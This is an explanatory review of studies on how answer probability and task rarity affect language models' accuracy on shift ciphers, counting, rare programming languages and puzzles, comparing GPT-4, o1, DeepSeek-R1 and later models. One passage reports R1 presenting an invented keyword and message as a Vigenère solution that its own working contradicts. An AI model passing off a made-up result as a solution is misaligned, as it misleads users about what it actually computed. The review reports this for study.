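| Cipher and words | All letters right | Final answer right | Letters right, answer wrong | Letters wrong, answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rot-13, likely | 16 | 70 | 1 | 55 |
| rot-13, unlikely | 16 | 26 | 9 | 19 |
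| rot-4, likely | 26 | 53 | 7 | 34 |
| rot-4, unlikely | 21 | 8 | 14 | 1 |

GPT-4's accuracy on rot-13 rose from 26% for unlikely words to 70% for likely ones when only the probability of the answer changed. The model wrote a fully correct set of letters equally often for both, so most of the difference seems to have arisen after it wrote the letters. Probability may still have had some effect on the letters, because the counts don't distinguish a set with one wrong letter from a set with seven, and the incorrect sets for likely words may have had fewer errors.

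A model that gets each letter right 77% of the time will get all seven right only about 16% of the time, so the low numbers in the second column are less surprising than they look.

For likely words, GPT-4's preference for ordinary text mostly corrected spelling errors. It corrected 55 of the 84 rot-13 words with at least one wrong letter and introduced an error into only one of the 16 that were fully correct. For unlikely words, it introduced errors into nine of the 16 that were fully correct. Prabhakar and colleagues write that final answers were generally less accurate than the written letters, but in these counts that is true only for unlikely words in rot-4. In the other three rows, the final answers were more accurate.

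GPT-4 also seems to have sometimes recalled an answer directly. It got 19 unlikely words right in rot-13 despite wrong letters in its written steps, but only one in rot-4. A general preference for likely words can't easily explain this difference, because it should help equally in both ciphers. Prabhakar and colleagues propose that GPT-4 had two paths to an answer in rot-13, one through its written steps and one straight from the ciphertext. In rot-4, it may have had only the path through its written steps.

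A later experiment shows that next-word training can produce both paths. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) trained small networks on arithmetic problems with one written intermediate step, such as 2 × 9 − 19, then 18 − 19, then the answer. They corrupted that step in some training examples. With little corruption, the network based its answer on the written step, even when the researchers swapped in a different one. Above a certain level of corruption, the network largely ignored the step and worked out the answer from the original problem. Nobody has shown that GPT-4 learned its two paths this way.

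On other tasks, there is more evidence that probability affects the steps themselves. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, studied OLMo 2, whose pretraining text is public. For each token in a faulty step, they checked whether the more probable of the model's top 20 candidates were also the ones that most often followed the preceding words in the pretraining text. In one example, the model miscounted the items in a list and wrote "appearing 5 times", which begins with the common phrase "appearing 5". Such local patterns were the strongest influence they identified for up to 67% of wrong tokens. The measure is a correlation, so it can't show that the common phrase caused the mistake.

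The same study compared common and rare versions of four tasks, three of them both with and without written reasoning.

| OLMo 2's task | Steps, common | Steps, rare | No steps, common | No steps, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating a formula | 89.8% | 39.3% | 33.3% | 11.3% |
| Counting | 43.1% | 19.2% | 40.5% | 21.4% |
| Capitalizing a title | 26.7% | 53.1% | 87.5% | 47.8% |

Li and colleagues conclude that writing out the reasoning widens the accuracy gap between common and rare versions of a task, except for capitalization. For formulas, the gap grew from 22 percentage points to about 50. But accuracy without written steps was too low for the gap to be much larger, and the ratio of common to rare accuracy fell from about 2.9 to 2.3 when steps were added. Some of the rare versions were also harder because they had longer lists or more digits.

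GPT-4's cipher results have a similar problem. With the standard prompt, it scored zero at most shifts, so its accuracy at those shifts could not differ between likely and unlikely words. Writing out the reasoning raised accuracy enough for a difference to appear. A wider gap is therefore not good evidence that the reasoning strengthened the model's bias toward likely text.

### What the written steps contribute

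Prabhakar and colleagues also tested whether the steps help because of what they contain or because they give the model more time to compute. They told GPT-4 to work through the letters as before but to write an asterisk in place of each one. In a second version, they asked it to think about the correct letter without writing it down. Both times, accuracy dropped to about the level of the standard prompt. The answers were often likely words loosely related to codes and computers, such as "encryption", "Javascript" and "Instagram". GPT-4 seems to have relied on its prior when there were no written letters to constrain its answer.

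The letters in the worked example mattered much less. In one test, the researchers replaced the decoded letters in the example with random ones. In another, the prompt described rot-13 but the example used rot-14. In both tests, GPT-4 did about as well as it did with a correct example. It apparently took the layout from the example and the rule from the description or its training. This makes it hard to argue that the model learned the cipher from the prompt. It also means task frequency could affect the result, since a model that relies on what it already knows will do better with a familiar shift.

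*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) reports that accuracy was 49.9% with no reasoning in the prompt and 84.2% with a complete chain of thought. Scrambling the reasoning showed that the benefit depended strongly on the words and short phrases, and much less on the order of the argument as a whole.

### Tests on later assistants

Several later studies have repeated parts of the design on newer assistants, but none appears to have repeated all of it, with every shift and all five groups of words.

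Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, tested GPT-4o on 25 English texts and 25 texts made of nonsense words. When they asked it only to decode a message, the model still wrote out every letter.

| GPT-4o's decoding accuracy | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |

Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorized the enciphered forms of English words. That is plausible for a shift of 3, but less so for shifts of 6 and 9, which are rarer. A preference for likely output would explain the gap at all three shifts. Nonsense words may also break into less familiar tokens, a difference that Prabhakar and colleagues reduced by using only two-token words.

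Musawi and Lu also asked GPT-4o to write a complete table of letter substitutions before its answer. The tables were correct, but the model still had to apply them to every letter in one go. At a shift of 9, only 2% of its answers on English text were right, counting encoding and decoding together.

*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) set a harder test, giving models three examples of a cipher and leaving them to infer the rule. Models often wrote a synonym of the correct word, which means they had decoded part of the message and guessed the rest from context. Adding noise to the 40 most predictable messages, to make them less predictable, cut Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 59% to 25%.

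Newer models may not all favor the same shifts. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, prompted small Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 models to identify which shift had produced a random string of letters. Every shift was equally plausible, but each model favored some, and which ones differed between models. These models wrote no reasoning, but the result suggests that counts from web text are only a rough guide to which shifts a particular model favors.

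Better instructions can reduce the disadvantage of rare shifts. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reused the most likely group of words from the 2024 study. When simply asked to reason step by step, the largest Llama 3.1 model decoded 44% of the words and GPT-4o decoded 80%. When each model first wrote its own detailed instructions from a few sample questions, the scores rose to 61% and 85%. Among the largest models compared, the gains were greater at the less common shifts, perhaps because the instructions explained how to wrap around the end of the alphabet. The study used only likely words, so it didn't test whether better instructions would also help with unlikely ones.

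## How accurate was o1 on rare tasks and unlikely answers?

o1 was far more accurate than earlier models on rare tasks, but it still made many more errors when the correct answer was unlikely text. In the shift cipher test, it decoded 92% of the likeliest messages and 47% of the least likely ones. McCoy and colleagues reported these results in October 2024, a month after OpenAI released an early version of o1. Theirs was the first direct test of probability effects in a reasoning model.

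### What was known about o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the announcement of o1, describes large-scale reinforcement learning that improved the model's use of its chain of thought. Accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning about each question. OpenAI hid the chain of thought from users, so McCoy and colleagues could see o1's answers and how many reasoning tokens it used, but not the reasoning itself.

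A later OpenAI report, *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), supports their guess that o1 was also trained heavily on next-word prediction, because it mentions a data cutoff for "both pretraining and RL".

The o1 results come from o1-preview, which had less reinforcement learning than the finished o1. The finished model did much better on some tests. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult math exam for high school students, OpenAI's assistant GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems in one attempt, o1-preview solved 45%, and the finished o1 solved 74%. The results on probability effects therefore describe an early stage of this kind of training. OpenAI has since deprecated o1-preview.

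McCoy and colleagues ran only some of their earlier tests on o1, leaving out those with many examples because the model was expensive. It cost $60 per million output tokens, according to OpenAI's developer page *o1 Preview*, and wrote a long chain of thought for every item. The counting test, with 3,000 lists, would have cost about $360, assuming 2,000 tokens per list.

The cuts removed some of the most informative comparisons. Testing all 25 shifts had given the clearest task-frequency result for GPT-4, but the study tested o1-preview on only one common shift (13) and one rare shift (12). The study also has no results on input probability.

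### Unlikely answers

McCoy and colleagues tested whether output probability affected accuracy on four tasks: decoding a shift cipher, decoding Pig Latin, swapping articles and reversing lists. o1 was less accurate on unlikely answers in all four, as the five earlier models generally were. It often scored higher than those models and did especially well on article swapping, where GPT-4 had nearly always failed on unlikely sentences.

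Whether the effect was smaller in o1 than in GPT-4 depends on the measure. The table uses the cipher results, the only ones of the four for which the o1 study gives exact accuracies.

| Decoding a shift cipher | Likely messages | Unlikely messages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 51% | 13% | 38 points |
| o1-preview | 92% | 47% | 45 points |

GPT-4 was about four times as accurate on likely messages as on unlikely ones, compared with about twice as accurate for o1. But o1 made more than six times as many errors on unlikely messages as on likely ones, while GPT-4 made less than twice as many. With about 100 messages in each condition, o1's 45-point accuracy gap is far too large to be chance. These figures give little reason to think the effect shrank, but they don't show that it grew either, because the seven-point difference between the two models' gaps could easily be chance.

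On *CipherBank*, the benchmark in which models infer a cipher from three examples, the accuracy of o1-mini, a smaller model in the same series, fell from 24% to 6% when Li and colleagues added noise to predictable messages. Noise can make a message harder to decode for reasons other than its lower probability, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison of sentences that need the same steps. The finished o1's wrong answers on this benchmark were often close to the right ones, which suggests that it frequently found the rule but made mistakes applying it.

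### Rare tasks

The results on task frequency looked very different at first. McCoy and colleagues gave o1 a common and a rare version of each of five tasks. The rare version of Pig Latin was Boar Etruscan, which they had invented for the earlier study. It adds "uv" instead of "ay", so "main" becomes "ainmuv" instead of "ainmay". The rare acronyms used the second letter of each word, so "prequel leaping ascetic splurge policed invader edifice" gives RESPOND.

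| Task | Common version | Rare version | o1 on the original items | o1 on harder items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | rot-13 | rot-12 | About equal | Better on rot-13 |
| Sorting words | Alphabetical | Reverse alphabetical | About equal | Better on alphabetical |
| Writing Pig Latin | Adds "ay" | Adds "uv" | About equal | Not tested |
| Forming acronyms | First letters | Second letters | 100% and 99.9% | Not tested |
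| Linear function | (9/5)x + 32 | (7/5)x + 31 | About equal | Not tested |

o1 improved most on rare tasks. Each of the five earlier models had done much worse on the rare version of at least some tasks. For example, all five had been much less accurate on second-letter acronyms, while o1 got almost every one right.

Equal scores could mean that rarity no longer mattered to o1, or they could be a ceiling effect, in which a real difference doesn't show because accuracy is near 100% in both conditions. The invented figures below show how much accuracy would fall at different levels of difficulty if the rare version of a task always tripled the odds of an error.

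| Invented case | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Moderately hard items | 92% | 79% |
| Hard items | 80% | 57% |

A test with 100 questions would most likely show no difference on the easy items, but the difference on the hard items would be obvious.

McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. In the original sorting test, the first letter of each word was usually enough to place it. In the new one, every word began with "i", so o1 had to compare at least the second letters. On this harder test, o1 now did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order.

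The cipher test compared rot-13 with rot-12 on messages of different output probability, because unlikely messages were already known to be harder for o1. o1 decoded the two ciphers about equally well when the messages were likely, but did better on rot-13 when the messages were of medium or low probability.

### How strong is the evidence on rare tasks?

o1 showed the predicted effect of task frequency on both of the harder tests, which is good evidence that the original items were too easy to reveal it. The theory can therefore be tested even on a model with near-perfect scores. But McCoy and colleagues made only two of the five tasks harder. o1's equal scores on the common and rare versions of the other three (acronyms, Pig Latin and linear functions) could mean either that those tasks were also too easy or that the effect had disappeared. o1 used far more reasoning tokens on second-letter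 acronyms than on first-letter ones, which favors the first explanation for that task.

A ceiling effect doesn't fully explain the cipher results. o1 made errors on about 8% of the likely messages, so its accuracy had some room to be lower on rot-12. If rot-12 had tripled the odds of an error, accuracy would have fallen to about 79%, and a test with 100 messages would probably have detected that.

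The Bayesian argument offers another explanation. When the message is an ordinary sentence, the prior favors the right answer, which can make up for some uncertainty about the cipher. The less likely messages may have revealed o1's weakness on rot-12 by removing that help, as well as by lowering accuracy overall.

The pairs also differ in ways other than frequency. Rot-13, unlike rot-12, uses the same shift to encode and decode. A model might sort a list in reverse by sorting it alphabetically and then reversing it, which adds a step. Because alphabetical lists are common in web text, output probability could also explain part of the sorting difference. McCoy and colleagues had controlled for this in the earlier study, but for o1 they reported only accuracies with standard errors.

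One result from Li and colleagues' benchmark fits less well with an effect of task frequency. The finished o1 decoded 60% of messages in rot-13 but 79% in Atbash, a cipher that swaps a with z, b with y and so on. Atbash is presumably less common online than rot-13, and most of the assistants scored lower on it. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for example, scored 38% on rot-13 and 3% on Atbash. However, the models had to work out each rule from examples, so these scores combine finding the rule with applying it, and the two ciphers differ in more than how common they are.

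The evidence that output probability affects o1 is much stronger than the evidence that task frequency does. Output probability had an effect in four tasks without any change to the test items. The effect of task frequency was much smaller than in earlier models, and it appeared in accuracy only when the items were hard.

### Did reinforcement learning cause the improvement?

Reinforcement learning, which OpenAI emphasized, may explain o1's gains on rare tasks, but o1 also differed in several other ways from the June 2023 version of GPT-4 it was compared with.

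o1-preview's base model was probably newer than GPT-4's, and better pretraining alone could have improved its performance on rare tasks. OpenAI hasn't published how its models are related, but the AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* offers an outside guess, describing o1-preview as the prototype from a program, begun around 2023 or 2024, that trained base models on automatically graded problems and high-quality data.

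o1 also wrote out its reasoning on every question, while the scores for GPT-4 came from plain prompts. Written steps had made GPT-4 much better at shift ciphers too. In the study by Prabhakar and colleagues, they still left a gap of 44 points between likely and unlikely words in rot-13, almost the same as o1's 45. Single words and whole sentences are not directly comparable, but GPT-4 with written steps is a fairer baseline for o1 than GPT-4 without them.

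McCoy and colleagues also sampled the models differently, running the earlier ones at temperature 0 and o1 at its default settings. According to *Reasoning models*, a copy of OpenAI's guide for developers, the temperature was fixed at 1 while o1 was in beta. The difference in temperature alone can change the size of an accuracy gap. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 90% on a common task and 60% on a rare one. At temperature 0 it would always choose the right answer on both, but at temperature 1 its accuracy would be 30 percentage points lower on the rare task.

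Reinforcement learning for reasoning wasn't the only way to get better at ciphers. In *CipherBank*, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Li and colleagues did not class as a reasoning model, decoded 83% of rot-13 messages, compared with 60% for the finished o1. Across all nine ciphers, it scored 45%, compared with 41% for o1.

But o1 had a large advantage on one unusual cipher, which replaces each letter with the two letters on either side of it. o1 scored 50%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5% and both versions of GPT-4o scored less than 1%. Li and colleagues based this cipher on an example that OpenAI had used to demonstrate o1. o1 may have been better at working out unfamiliar rules, but it may also have been trained on similar puzzles. If so, the cipher wasn't necessarily rare in o1's training data, even though it is rare on the web.

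To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers would have to test one base model before and after that training, with the same prompts and sampling. The comparison with GPT-4 shows that a model with this training can still have probability effects, but not how much the training reduced them.

### Where the remaining effect might come from

McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible sources of the probability effects in o1. The first is text generation. o1's hidden chain of thought may be biased toward likely text, as the written reasoning of earlier assistants was.

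The second is the choice between lines of reasoning. If o1 considers several and picks one, it may favor the one whose answer sounds most plausible. This would add a preference for likely text or strengthen an existing one.

Outsiders didn't know whether o1 made such a choice. According to *o1 a technical primer*, it used no explicit search algorithm, and reinforcement learning improved its ability to search within a single chain of thought. That would rule out a separate program for comparing chains, but o1 could still be biased toward plausible answers. OpenAI describes o1 as learning to correct its mistakes and to try another approach when one isn't working. A model decoding a cipher could easily use plausibility to judge whether its approach is working. An ordinary sentence is almost certainly a sign that the method worked, but the model may abandon a correct answer like "Are their jungle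 of dogs a yet climbing own?" because it looks like a mistake.

Most messages make sense, so checking that a decoded message does too is usually a good strategy. A preference for plausible answers could therefore come from training that rewards correct answers, as well as from next-word prediction. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, and o1's reasoning, which might have helped, was hidden.

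McCoy and colleagues were unsure what would remove the effects completely. One option they proposed was adding a component that makes no probabilistic judgments, such as a module that runs Python code. A short program decodes rot-12 as reliably as rot-13, whether or not the result is good English. OpenAI trained the finished o1 to write and run code, according to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, but had not trained o1-preview to do so.

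## Do reasoning models released since o1 still show the effects?

Reasoning models released since o1 probably still show the effects, but the evidence is indirect. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a current frontier model in which output probability or task frequency varies while the steps stay the same. The closest tests used reasoning models from early 2025. Studies of newer models mostly compare tasks that differ in difficulty as well as in how common they are.

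These studies show that the effects have become harder to find. Reasoning models now succeed at many rare tasks on which GPT-4 nearly always failed. But some express doubt about correct answers that look unlikely, and models from 2026 still tend to give round numbers when they miscount.

### Shift ciphers

The best evidence on task frequency comes from o3-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in January 2025. Chen and colleagues tested it on 25 words for each of the 25 shifts and told it not to use code. It decoded 93.6% of the words at low reasoning effort, 97.4% at medium and 98.4% at high.

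These averages limit how large the effect of task frequency can be. Of the 625 words, 550 used one of the 22 rarer shifts (all except 1, 3 and 13). At the highest setting, o3-mini made 10 errors. Even if all 10 were on the rarer shifts, its accuracy there would still be 98.2%. At the lowest setting, with 40 errors, it would be at least 92.7%. GPT-4 had decoded less than 3% of messages at each of these shifts, though it had to decode whole sentences and did so without writing out steps.

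A gap of less than two points on easy items could be larger on hard ones. Chen and colleagues used only the most likely group of words from the 2024 study, so the prior nearly always favored the right answer. o1 did worse on rot-12 than on rot-13 only when the messages were less likely. The next step would be to test o3-mini on the unlikely words too.

Accuracy can also drop for reasons unrelated to probability. When o3-mini was given a different prompt with an instruction to write out a strategy first, its score at the highest setting fell to 24.6%. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to answers in the wrong format.

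Musawi and Lu did vary output probability in a reasoning model. They gave QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, 25 texts made of nonsense words at shifts of 3, 6 and 9, and it decoded none of them. Their main results for this model don't include a matching figure for English, so the zero score alone is weak evidence of a probability effect. The model's reasoning is more informative, because it often doubted its own answer on the grounds that the decoded text was not English, and it kept reasoning until it reached the token limit.

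DeepSeek-R1 behaved similarly on the one nonsense text it was given. It decoded the text correctly, but only after a long chain of thought in which it repeatedly wrote that the result "does not make sense in English". QwQ-32B's reasoning also contains such comments, but o1's reasoning was hidden.

The doubts were reasonable, since the prompt gave no warning that a message might be nonsense. But they still count as a probability effect. Once the shift was known, decoding nonsense took the same steps as decoding English, yet the models needed extra effort or failed to give the right answer when that answer was unlikely.

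Encoding was harder for R1. Musawi and Lu asked it five times to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3, which gives "udnler coptzh". R1 was wrong every time, although it could write the correct letters in its reasoning. Four of the five answers had the right letters but with two adjacent ones swapped. Two of those four ended in "thz" instead of "tzh", which may reflect how common "th" is in English, but one string is too little evidence to be sure.

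### CipherBank's results by cipher

Li and colleagues tested R1 and V3 on *CipherBank*, where models infer each cipher from examples. V3 is an assistant that DeepSeek built on the same base model as R1.

| Cipher | How it changes the message | V3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-13 | Shifts each letter 13 places | 32% | 73% |
| Atbash | Swaps a with z, b with y and so on | 15% | 59% |
| Polybius | Replaces each letter with its position in a grid | 2% | 44% |
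| DualAvgCode | Replaces each letter with its two neighbors | 0.4% | 24% |
| ParityShift | Changes letters according to odd or even codes | 1% | 13% |
| Reverse | Writes the message backward | 28% | 11% |
| WordShift | Moves letters around within each word | 8% | 8% |
| SwapPairs | Swaps neighboring characters | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Vigenère | Shifts letters by amounts set by a keyword | 0.8% | 0.4% |

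R1 did best on rot-13, as we would expect if task frequency affected performance, but its other scores fit that explanation poorly. It almost never solved Vigenère, one of the best-known ciphers. Writing text backward is simple and presumably common, yet R1 scored lower on it than V3 did, and lower than R1 scored on DualAvgCode, which is much more unusual. Li and colleagues did not measure how often any of these ciphers appears in text, and they ranked the ciphers from basic to expert, so the effects of frequency and difficulty are hard to separate.

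Much of R1's difficulty was in finding the rule. When Li and colleagues told the models which cipher had been used, R1's score rose by 31.8 points, compared with 5.3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CipherBank's scores therefore underestimate how well R1 could apply an unfamiliar rule once it knew the rule.

The types of errors are more informative about output probability. Li and colleagues compared the mistakes of the three best assistants with those of the three best reasoning models. The assistants more often added, dropped or rearranged words, which the researchers attributed to favoring fluent text over exact decoding. The reasoning models more often made mistakes in the reasoning itself, sometimes by overcomplicating an easy cipher. This hints that training for reasoning weakens the preference for fluent text, although the study compared shares of each group's errors, not error rates.

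Both groups often got names wrong. Names are harder to guess from context than ordinary words, so a model that decodes part of a message and guesses the rest should make more mistakes on names.

*New Trends for Modern Machine Translation with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) includes an example in which R1 failed to decode "Mwsimpqvpmss" from a Vigenère cipher without the keyword. R1 reasoned for 673 seconds, then gave the keyword as "KEY" and the message as "MESSAGE IS HI". Its own sample calculation turned the first letter into C, not M, and the message is one letter shorter than the ciphertext. R1 seems to have found words that suited the situation and presented them as a solution, much as GPT-4 had offered "encryption" when it could not write out the letters. The paper chose this failure as an example, so it doesn't show how often R1 did this.

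These early reasoning models all date from 2024 and early 2025, and their developers have since replaced them, so their scores are not a guide to what current models can decode.

### Counting

Counting tasks show more clearly how newer models fail. In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, Dai and Fan asked more than 100 model versions to count repeated symbols, such as a long row of the letter a, and lengthened the rows until each model stopped being reliable. The rule is the same for every row, and the task requires no knowledge except how to count.

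The models' accuracy fell abruptly rather than gradually as length increased. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, counted exactly up to a certain length and then gave round numbers such as 500, 1,000 or 2,000, even when they were far from the true count. Across all the models, wrong answers clustered on multiples of 10 and 100, and 500 was the most common.

This is close to what the Bayesian argument predicts for a model that has lost count. Its output should resemble the prior, which favors round numbers because they are common in text.

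However, Dai and Fan didn't compare the wrong answers with how often each number appears in text. People also use round numbers to show that they are estimating, and a model could have learned that convention. To separate the effect of this convention from the effect of frequency, someone would have to check whether a model picks 500 more often than equally round numbers that are less common in text.

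Dai and Fan compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of the same models. The reasoning versions often used several times as many tokens, but the length they could count reliably barely changed and sometimes fell.

They also looked inside Gemma 3, an open Google assistant, which made its first error at 27 items and then repeatedly answered 60 and later 100. A signal in the network rose with the true count while the answers were correct, but this pattern broke down when the errors began. Gemma 3 had therefore probably lost the count, unlike the small Llama 3 model that wrote the right letters and then the wrong word. Telling a model to ignore its prior can help only if the model still has the right information.

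### Unusual number bases and programming languages

Researchers can also make a familiar task rare by changing its rules. For instance, adding in base 7 uses the same carrying procedure as adding in base 10, but base 10 is far more common in text. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open reasoning models addition and multiplication problems in both bases, with the same range of digits and 32 attempts per problem.

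Problems with the same number of digits can take more steps in one base than in another. A model can recall that 6 × 5 is 30 in base 10, but it may have to work out that the answer in base 7 is 42. It may also convert the problem to base 10 and back. Scores also depend on the number of attempts. Liu and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy on the first attempt could differ greatly in how many problems they solved at least once over repeated attempts, so a low score on one attempt at a rare task doesn't mean the model can't do it.

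Programming languages differ much more in frequency. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on 80 short programming problems solvable in any general-purpose language. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript, but no model solved more than 11.2% in any of five "esoteric" languages, which people designed as jokes or experiments. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores in these languages by an average of only 0.8 percentage points.

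Sharma and Chopra estimated how common each language is by counting public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Python had about 685,000, and Brainfuck, the most popular of the five, had about 2,000. But these languages are also deliberately hard to program in. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells, raise or lower a cell by one, read or print a character, and mark the start and end of a loop. Even adding two numbers takes some planning, and the programs a model must write have different steps from the Python ones.

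Among the rare languages, the scores don't follow the project counts. The table shows results for GPT-5.4, OpenAI's 2026 model, at a very high reasoning setting. In the first test, it had at most five attempts at each problem, and the figures are from the best of several prompting methods. In the second test, it worked as an agent.

| Language | Projects on GitHub | First test | As an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
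| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6% | 99% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 100% |

The last column comes from *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), which reported higher scores than the original ones within about three months. The agents could edit files, run programs without limit and submit up to three solutions per problem. GPT-5.4 averaged 99.7% across the four languages and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9%. A smaller version of GPT-5.4 scored 32.5%, so tools alone were not enough for a high score.

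In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two best agents often avoided writing the rare language directly. For Brainfuck, they wrote Python programs that produced the code. On one problem, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck directly, which failed. It then wrote a Python program whose output was 13 times as long and passed every test.

Sharma and colleagues then banned these generators and made the agents write Brainfuck directly. GPT-5.4's score fell from 79 of 80 problems to 29, and Opus 4.6's from 64 to 27. The generators had let the agents avoid their weakness in the rare language by turning the task into a more common one. McCoy and colleagues proposed a similar remedy for o1, which was to hand the exact work to ordinary code.

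A generator also keeps track of memory cells that the agent would otherwise have to follow by hand, so even a person who knew both languages equally well would probably prefer to use one. The drop therefore doesn't measure an effect of task frequency. But the experiment does show that success on a rare task can depend on whether a model has a familiar way to do it. Weaker agents gained almost nothing from written advice to use generators, but when Sharma and colleagues gave them working Python components, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 Brainfuck problems to 64.

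### Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested reasoning models such as R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on puzzles of increasing size, with 25 attempts at each size. It suggested that a scarcity of training examples might explain a surprising difference in the models' performance on two of the puzzles.

In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

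Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves. With ten disks, it often made about 100 correct moves before its first mistake. But it failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, making its first mistake after about four. Shojaee and colleagues propose that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models' training data contained few of them.

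They didn't count examples, and their explanation doesn't fit the case very well. The puzzle with three pairs and a two-seat boat is centuries old, is usually told about jealous husbands and their wives, and has a well-known solution in 11 crossings. The scarcity of larger puzzles can't explain a failure at this size. Changing the characters to actors and agents might have made a familiar puzzle hard to recognize, which would be a kind of frequency effect, but testing that would require giving the models both versions.

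The puzzles also differ in the kind of work they require. A short rule generates every move in Tower of Hanoi, so a model that knows the rule doesn't have to search. In River Crossing, the player has to look ahead and check everyone's position at each step. Shojaee and colleagues point out that River Crossing with three pairs has far fewer possible sequences of moves than a large Tower of Hanoi, but the number of sequences matters only to a solver that searches through them.

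The study became known mainly for its claim that accuracy collapses to zero beyond a certain puzzle size, and critics raised two objections. First, the models had to write out every move. Tower of Hanoi with thirteen disks takes 8,191 moves, so at eight tokens per move, the list alone would exceed the limit of about 64,000 tokens. Second, River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs with a three-seat boat, so a model could not get those items right.

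Shojaee and colleagues found that models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, then fewer near the collapse. Token use was usually well below the limit, so most of the models were not cut off partway, though they may have stopped early because a full answer would have been too long. Neither objection affects the comparison between five disks and three pairs, because the answers are short and both puzzles have solutions.

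A smaller result from the same study may be better evidence that exposure matters. The models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although human contestants did better in 2025. The human scores provide an independent measure of difficulty, which the puzzle comparison lacked. One explanation is that the models remembered 2024 questions from their training data, which is a narrower effect than being practiced at a type of task.

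Nezhurina and colleagues kept difficulty constant in a simpler way, by changing only the numbers in a problem. In their "Alice in Wonderland" problem, Alice has some brothers and sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters her brother has. The answer is always one more than the number of Alice's sisters. Reasoning models did better than earlier assistants, but their accuracy still fluctuated between versions. Every version takes the same steps, so harder reasoning can't explain the fluctuations. They would count as a probability effect only if the errors fell mostly on the less common versions.

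### Historical ciphers

AFP reported in October 2026 that people were using general-purpose AI models to solve historical ciphers, some of them centuries old. Some of these ciphers presumably use methods far less common in training text than rot-12, so models can now solve some rare ciphers.

These successes are compatible with a strong preference for likely text, because the preference helps here. In a rot-13 test, the key is known, so only one message fits. A codebreaker without the key has many candidates. A cipher that replaces each letter with another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, and each one turns the ciphertext into some string of letters. The code "xqz" could stand for "the", "dog" or "cat". If every key is equally likely in advance, the likelihood is the same for all these strings, so the solver has to rely on the prior and choose the one that reads like language.

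When the message is long, a readable result is strong evidence that the key is right, because nearly all wrong keys produce gibberish. The habit of rejecting implausible answers therefore helps here, although it is a weakness in McCoy and colleagues' test.

The prior can also favor the wrong language. *Rashid* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.1 had to decipher texts in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French without being told the language. The model consistently gave English as the hidden language. When the text was in another script, its answers described the cipher as mapping English words or letters onto that script. English is presumably the most common language in its training data, though the test didn't measure this, and a prompt in English may also have encouraged the guess.

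This test took place months before the work on the historical ciphers. A person working on an old letter can also suggest a language, reject a bad reading and have the model run programs. The solved ciphers can't show how much the models depended on the text being likely, since the writers meant their messages to make sense. A historical message made of random words would test this, but neither the model nor the historian could easily confirm a solution.

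## Does a longer reasoning trace mark an improbable task or answer?

A longer trace can be a sign of an improbable task or answer, but only when the problems are alike in most other ways. o1 wrote more reasoning tokens when the correct answer was unlikely text. It also wrote far more on two rare tasks than on their common versions, although it was about as accurate on both. Reasoning models also write more when a problem takes more steps, when they recheck an answer they already have, and when training has made them verbose.

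### o1's token counts

McCoy and colleagues recorded how many reasoning tokens o1 used on each item and reported the median for each group. In all four tasks where they varied output probability, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely.

These counts add only a little to the accuracy results, since o1 also made more errors when the answer was unlikely. Each median includes both right and wrong answers, so part of the difference could come from items that o1 reasoned about at length and still got wrong.

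The token counts for rare tasks are more informative, because o1 was about equally accurate on the common and rare versions when tested on the original items. It used far more tokens to decode rot-12 than rot-13, and far more to form acronyms from second letters than from first letters. For Pig Latin, linear functions and sorting, it used about the same number of tokens for both versions.

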